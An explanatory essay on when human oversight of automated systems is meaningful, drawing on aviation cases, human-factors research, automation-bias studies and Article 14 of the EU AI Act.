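It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's errors only if that person could have prevented them. To prevent an error, people need information showing that something is going wrong, the skill to work out what to do instead, enough time to do it, and the authority to make their choice take effect, and all four are necessary. The co-pilots of Air France flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft but no training in flying it by hand at that altitude. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew about MCAS and switched it off, but had neither the time nor the physical means to recover.

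The fifth condition is that responsibility should match authority. Somebody can control a machine without answering for it, but managers and designers usually decide the staffing, displays and deadlines. If they never answer for the results, they have less reason to provide the other four conditions.

### Authority without control

Suppose software works out routes around a storm, and the traffic manager formally makes every decision because no route goes to an aircraft without the manager's approval. Each proposal appears on a screen with the flight number, a line on a map, the minutes saved and two buttons, Approve and Reject.

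During the storm, 40 proposals arrive in an hour. A log records who approves each one, but the manager has only 90 seconds per proposal and needs two minutes to judge one properly. If the manager rejects a proposal, the flight keeps heading for the storm until the manager works out another route by hand, which this manager last did a year ago.

| Condition | What is wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
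| Authority | Reject stops a route but puts nothing in its place | Offer the next-best routes and a way to draw one |
| Information | The screen hides the age of the radar picture and the other routes considered | Show both, and when the software will next revise its routes |
| Time | The manager has 90 seconds for a two-minute job | Ask only about routes outside agreed limits, or add a second manager |
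| Skill | The manager has had no practice for a year | Have the manager plan some routes by hand on ordinary days |
| Responsibility | The log names only the manager | Record the time available too, and make whoever set the workload answer for it |

As an invented example, suppose the manager has time to examine half of the proposals, spots 60 per cent of the bad routes among them, knows a better route for 80 per cent of those, and can put it into effect 95 per cent of the time. The manager will then correct about 23 bad routes in every 100. Being able to put the better route into effect every time would raise this only to 24, but having enough time to examine every proposal would double it to 46. A company that wants its staff to have more control should therefore look for the weakest condition before adding another way to override the computer.

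Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who manages human performance at Austria's air traffic service, makes similar recommendations in *Automate to illuminate*, an article from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services. She wants automation to show its assumptions and an estimate of how reliable its data are, for example when a radar is working poorly, so that supervisors know when to override the automation. Her organisation trains people for failures as well as normal operation, and she recommends ten-minute drills during ordinary work. The article gives no measurements of how well these practices work.

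### Billings's principles

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon who worked on aviation safety at NASA, started from the premise that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for a flight, and concluded that the pilot must be in command. To command, the pilot must be involved in the operation, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. Because automation can fail, the pilot must also be able to monitor it, which requires the automation to be predictable. People fail too, so Billings wanted automation to monitor them. The pilot and the automation must also each have information about the other's goals.

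Sidney Dekker, who worked for Billings as a research assistant, restates these principles for air traffic controllers in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014). He recalls that Billings was troubled by plans for "free flight", which left controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart even though planners accepted that controllers could not detect every conflict without automation. Billings thought it wrong to hold people responsible for something they did not have full authority over.

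Billings required automation to be predictable because a pilot recognizes a failure by comparing what the automation is doing with what it normally does. Suppose a properly working autopilot surprises its pilot once in ten flights and a fault causes a surprise once in 1,000. Only about one surprise in 100 then indicates a fault, and the pilot will learn to ignore them. If the working autopilot surprised the pilot only once in 1,000 flights, about half of the surprises would indicate a fault.

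The automation must also look predictable. Billings describes aircraft that climbed so fast towards a selected height that their pilots doubted the automation would level off. The automation was working properly, but when the pilots tried to slow the climb, they cancelled the function that would have levelled the aircraft off.

Billings recognized that predictability conflicts with adaptability. In an incident reported in 1976, a wide-body aircraft landed with its autopilot in a mode that let the crew steer through the control wheel. None of the crew noticed that the autopilot was still interpreting their inputs, and the tail struck the runway. Some airlines later disabled this mode on new aircraft. This made the automation easier to predict but left pilots with fewer options, which is a loss if they ever need the missing one.

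His principles allow some exceptions. Automation may take command in situations defined beforehand, as long as the pilot can easily override it. When there will be no time to explain a decision, the automation should prepare the pilot in advance, as TCAS does by warning of nearby traffic before it tells the crew to climb or descend.

Billings's reasoning is persuasive if its starting point is right. But an organisation can correct a mismatch between responsibility and authority either by giving a person more authority or by relieving that person of responsibility. Arnaldo and colleagues, who would limit automation according to the whole system's performance, could accept his reasoning and choose the second remedy. Someone else, such as the manufacturer, would then be responsible for the result.

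### Can high automation and high control coexist?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a design can have a lot of both automation and human control. He puts the two on separate axes. The ten-level scale of automation implies that a person loses control as the computer gains it, which he calls a mistake. He illustrates the two axes with four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief.

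| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock limits how often | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents an overdose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses doses from the time of day and body sensors |

Shneiderman prefers the design with high automation and high control, which would also explain the limits to the patient and let a hospital centre monitor hundreds of pumps. One of his everyday examples is the phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the user frames the picture and can correct the focus by touching the screen. Another is the lift, where passengers choose a floor while automation coordinates the cars and keeps the doors shut between floors.

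Shneiderman doesn't want high levels of both human control and automation everywhere. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people learn the piano because they want to play it themselves. He counts MCAS as excessive automation, but he also thinks people can have too much control. Aircraft guard against this with a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground.

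In these examples, the person controls the settings and limits, while the software makes the individual decisions. Whether that counts as control depends on what the person cares about. With the simple trigger, a patient gets either a standard dose or nothing. With the more automated pump, the patient decides when to ask and the software decides how much to give, so the patient may have better control of the pain but less ability to predict the dose. Most patients would be glad of that exchange, but a nurse watching for an overdose may not be, because the nurse needs to know which doses are normal.

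Control over settings is enough if the person would accept any choice the settings leave open, or can see a bad choice and reverse it in time. Lift passengers rarely care which car arrives, and photographers can usually take another picture. A traffic manager who limits software to two sectors is in a weaker position, because a permitted route may turn out to be dangerous when the aircraft has already flown part of it.

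The trade-off between workload and unpredictability has almost disappeared for lift passengers, largely because engineers standardized the shaft and added several independent safety systems. The traffic manager no longer has to predict or check every route, but now has to predict when the limits will stop suiting the weather. In the hospital, part of the work moves to the monitoring centre. If 300 pumps each raise an alarm once in ten hours, the centre gets 30 alarms an hour, and one person handling them would have two minutes for each.

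Shneiderman says that combining high automation with high control in complex, poorly understood tasks is still at the frontier of research, and he has no solution to the loss of skill or vigilance. He also has no objective measure of control, so a designer can place almost any product in the favoured quadrant and nobody can show that it belongs elsewhere. The framework refutes the idea that automation must always reduce control, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular design has reduced it.

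Researchers also disagree about whether to treat AI as a partner. Shneiderman thinks designers should stop regarding computers as teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI may collaborate with people, as long as the people lead and keep ultimate authority. The approval screen formally meets that condition, so the condition can't be enough by itself.

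### Withholding partial automation

*To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) proposes a "cliff-edge" principle to avoid the problem of people supervising nearly complete automation. Designers would keep a person in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand the task over in a single step.

The main reasons given for people being unprepared to take over from automation are over-reliance and loss of practice. Another problem cited is that automation tends to work in easy conditions and fail in hard ones, when the operator most needs help.

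The principle does allow automating small tasks that need little conscious thought, such as stability control in a car. For larger tasks, Young and Stanton would use the same sensors to inform people. For example, a system could warn the driver how quickly the car ahead is getting closer, instead of controlling the car's speed in traffic. They also ask whether better brake lights might work as well, since drivers find relative speed hard to judge.

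The main objection is that people could die while we wait for perfection. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) estimated that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, compared with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. Young and Stanton grant that the argument has some statistical merit. They reply that such estimates may leave out the harm caused when people supervise the automation poorly, and that giving drivers better information could provide some of the benefit in the meantime.

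This reply is stronger against partial automation than against driverless cars. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes, so withholding it may cause few deaths. But Waymo's driverless cars appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and a literal demand for perfection would have kept them off the road because they are imperfect. Waymo's history otherwise fits the principle quite well, because the company gave up an early driver-assistance feature and aimed for a car that needed no driver.

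The principle is also hard to apply to a long flight, because no autopilot can handle every emergency. Young and Stanton acknowledge that the merits of flying manually for so long are debatable.

### Using tools that are clearly better than people

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, would generally allow a decision tool in high-stakes work only if it is significantly better than people at the task. If no tool is good enough for the whole job, they would divide the job into parts, automate those that software does better, and give people absorbing work of their own instead of having them monitor the automated parts.

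They read the research as showing that training and warnings do little to prevent complacency about reliable but imperfect systems, even among experts. They argue that once a system is sufficiently better than a person, it no longer matters much if people follow it without thinking.

Their example of a good division is an injury claims system that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned to introduce in 2018. The corporation received about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96 per cent of them. Software would accept the simple claims and pass the rest to staff, but could never refuse a claim. An automatic decision therefore couldn't deny a claimant compensation, though it could cost the corporation money.

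This may also make it easier for staff to stay attentive. Suppose the software accepts 80 per cent of claims and makes no mistakes. Staff would then see 400,000 claims, including all 80,000 that deserve refusal, so one in five of the claims they see would deserve refusal instead of one in 25. However, they might start to treat every claim they see as suspicious.

The hardest part is establishing that a tool is better than people. Zerilli and colleagues use "near perfect" and "better-than-human" almost interchangeably, but a program that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases is far from perfect even if people are wrong in 30 per cent. Complacency still does harm if a careful reviewer could have caught half of the program's errors. An average can also hide the unusual cases that people would judge better, as in the deferral example. In one of their examples, a program predicted US Supreme Court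 rulings with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for legal experts. Few litigants would accept a judge who was wrong a quarter of the time, and predicting a ruling isn't the same as deciding a case well.

Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for tools that are plainly unreliable. People don't become complacent about such a tool, so it may be safe to consult when it draws on information they lack. The researchers urge great caution about this in high-stakes work, because as the tool improves, people may begin to rely on it without anyone noticing.

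### Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

Both recommendations assume that people review automation badly. Researchers call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output *automation bias*. It includes missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, and following the machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

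Unlike the chatbot experiment with doctors in Pakistan, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) included some participants without AI for comparison. Participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Access to an AI assistant raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Payment and feedback did not eliminate the pattern. At those rates, the assistant would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Relying on it may therefore be quite sensible for a person who can't tell when it is wrong, but it is a poor way to catch errors.

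Some errors can't be seen in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates, with and without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to about 90 per cent of cases. They weren't professional recruiters, but a recruiter would also find it hard to object, since each recommended candidate was suitable. Because the bias would show up only across many decisions, an employer needs somebody to keep a tally of them.

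The design of the task also affects how well people catch a computer's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct each error they flagged. A Reject button that creates two minutes' work has the same problem. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. In two experiments on judging defendants, Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect AI advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own. It therefore seems worthwhile to ask for the person's answer first, though this loses most of the time the tool might have saved.

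Zerilli and colleagues discuss two other remedies: holding people accountable and planting errors to keep reviewers alert. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people showed less automation bias if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Planting errors seems promising, but reviewers need to know afterwards which errors were planted, and a planted error must never reach a real aircraft or patient.

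The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate with help from a program that scores the risk. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program in those cases, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff were experienced and doing their normal job, so the result deserves more weight than another online experiment. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge a case without the score, whereas the manager at the approval screen has no comparable information.

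### When oversight moves the blame

Ben Green (2022) argues that many governments rely on human review without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be able to override the machine, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may even do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer.

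In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if necessary but was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named this inattention in the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

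The operator could have watched the road, and so had a chance to act. But only the operator faced a criminal charge, even though Uber had given the operator a job that people are known to do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm. This puts the burden on the people with the power to change the design. The main objection is that the requirement could delay useful tools while unaided officials go on making worse decisions. Human review can also be valuable even if it catches few errors, for example by giving people who are refused a benefit someone to appeal to. Neither point justifies claiming, without testing, that review makes an algorithm safe.

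### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
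- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because people who share a monitoring task may each put in less effort, as Zerilli and colleagues note.

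These requirements cover information and authority well. Article 26 addresses skill by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to ensure competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each decision, though a regulator could reasonably hold that oversight without enough time isn't effective.

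Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the focus on making overseers aware of the bias. Awareness is hard to enforce, they argue, and much of the bias comes from the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. The approval screen illustrates the problem. Its provider could add a warning about over-reliance and a list of the software's limits, and the manager would still have 90 seconds for a two-minute judgement. Much will depend on whether regulators test what overseers actually achieve. (Real air traffic software would mostly come under separate EU aviation law.)

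The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the law. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still unfinished.

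The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it for years without Article 14 applying to it.
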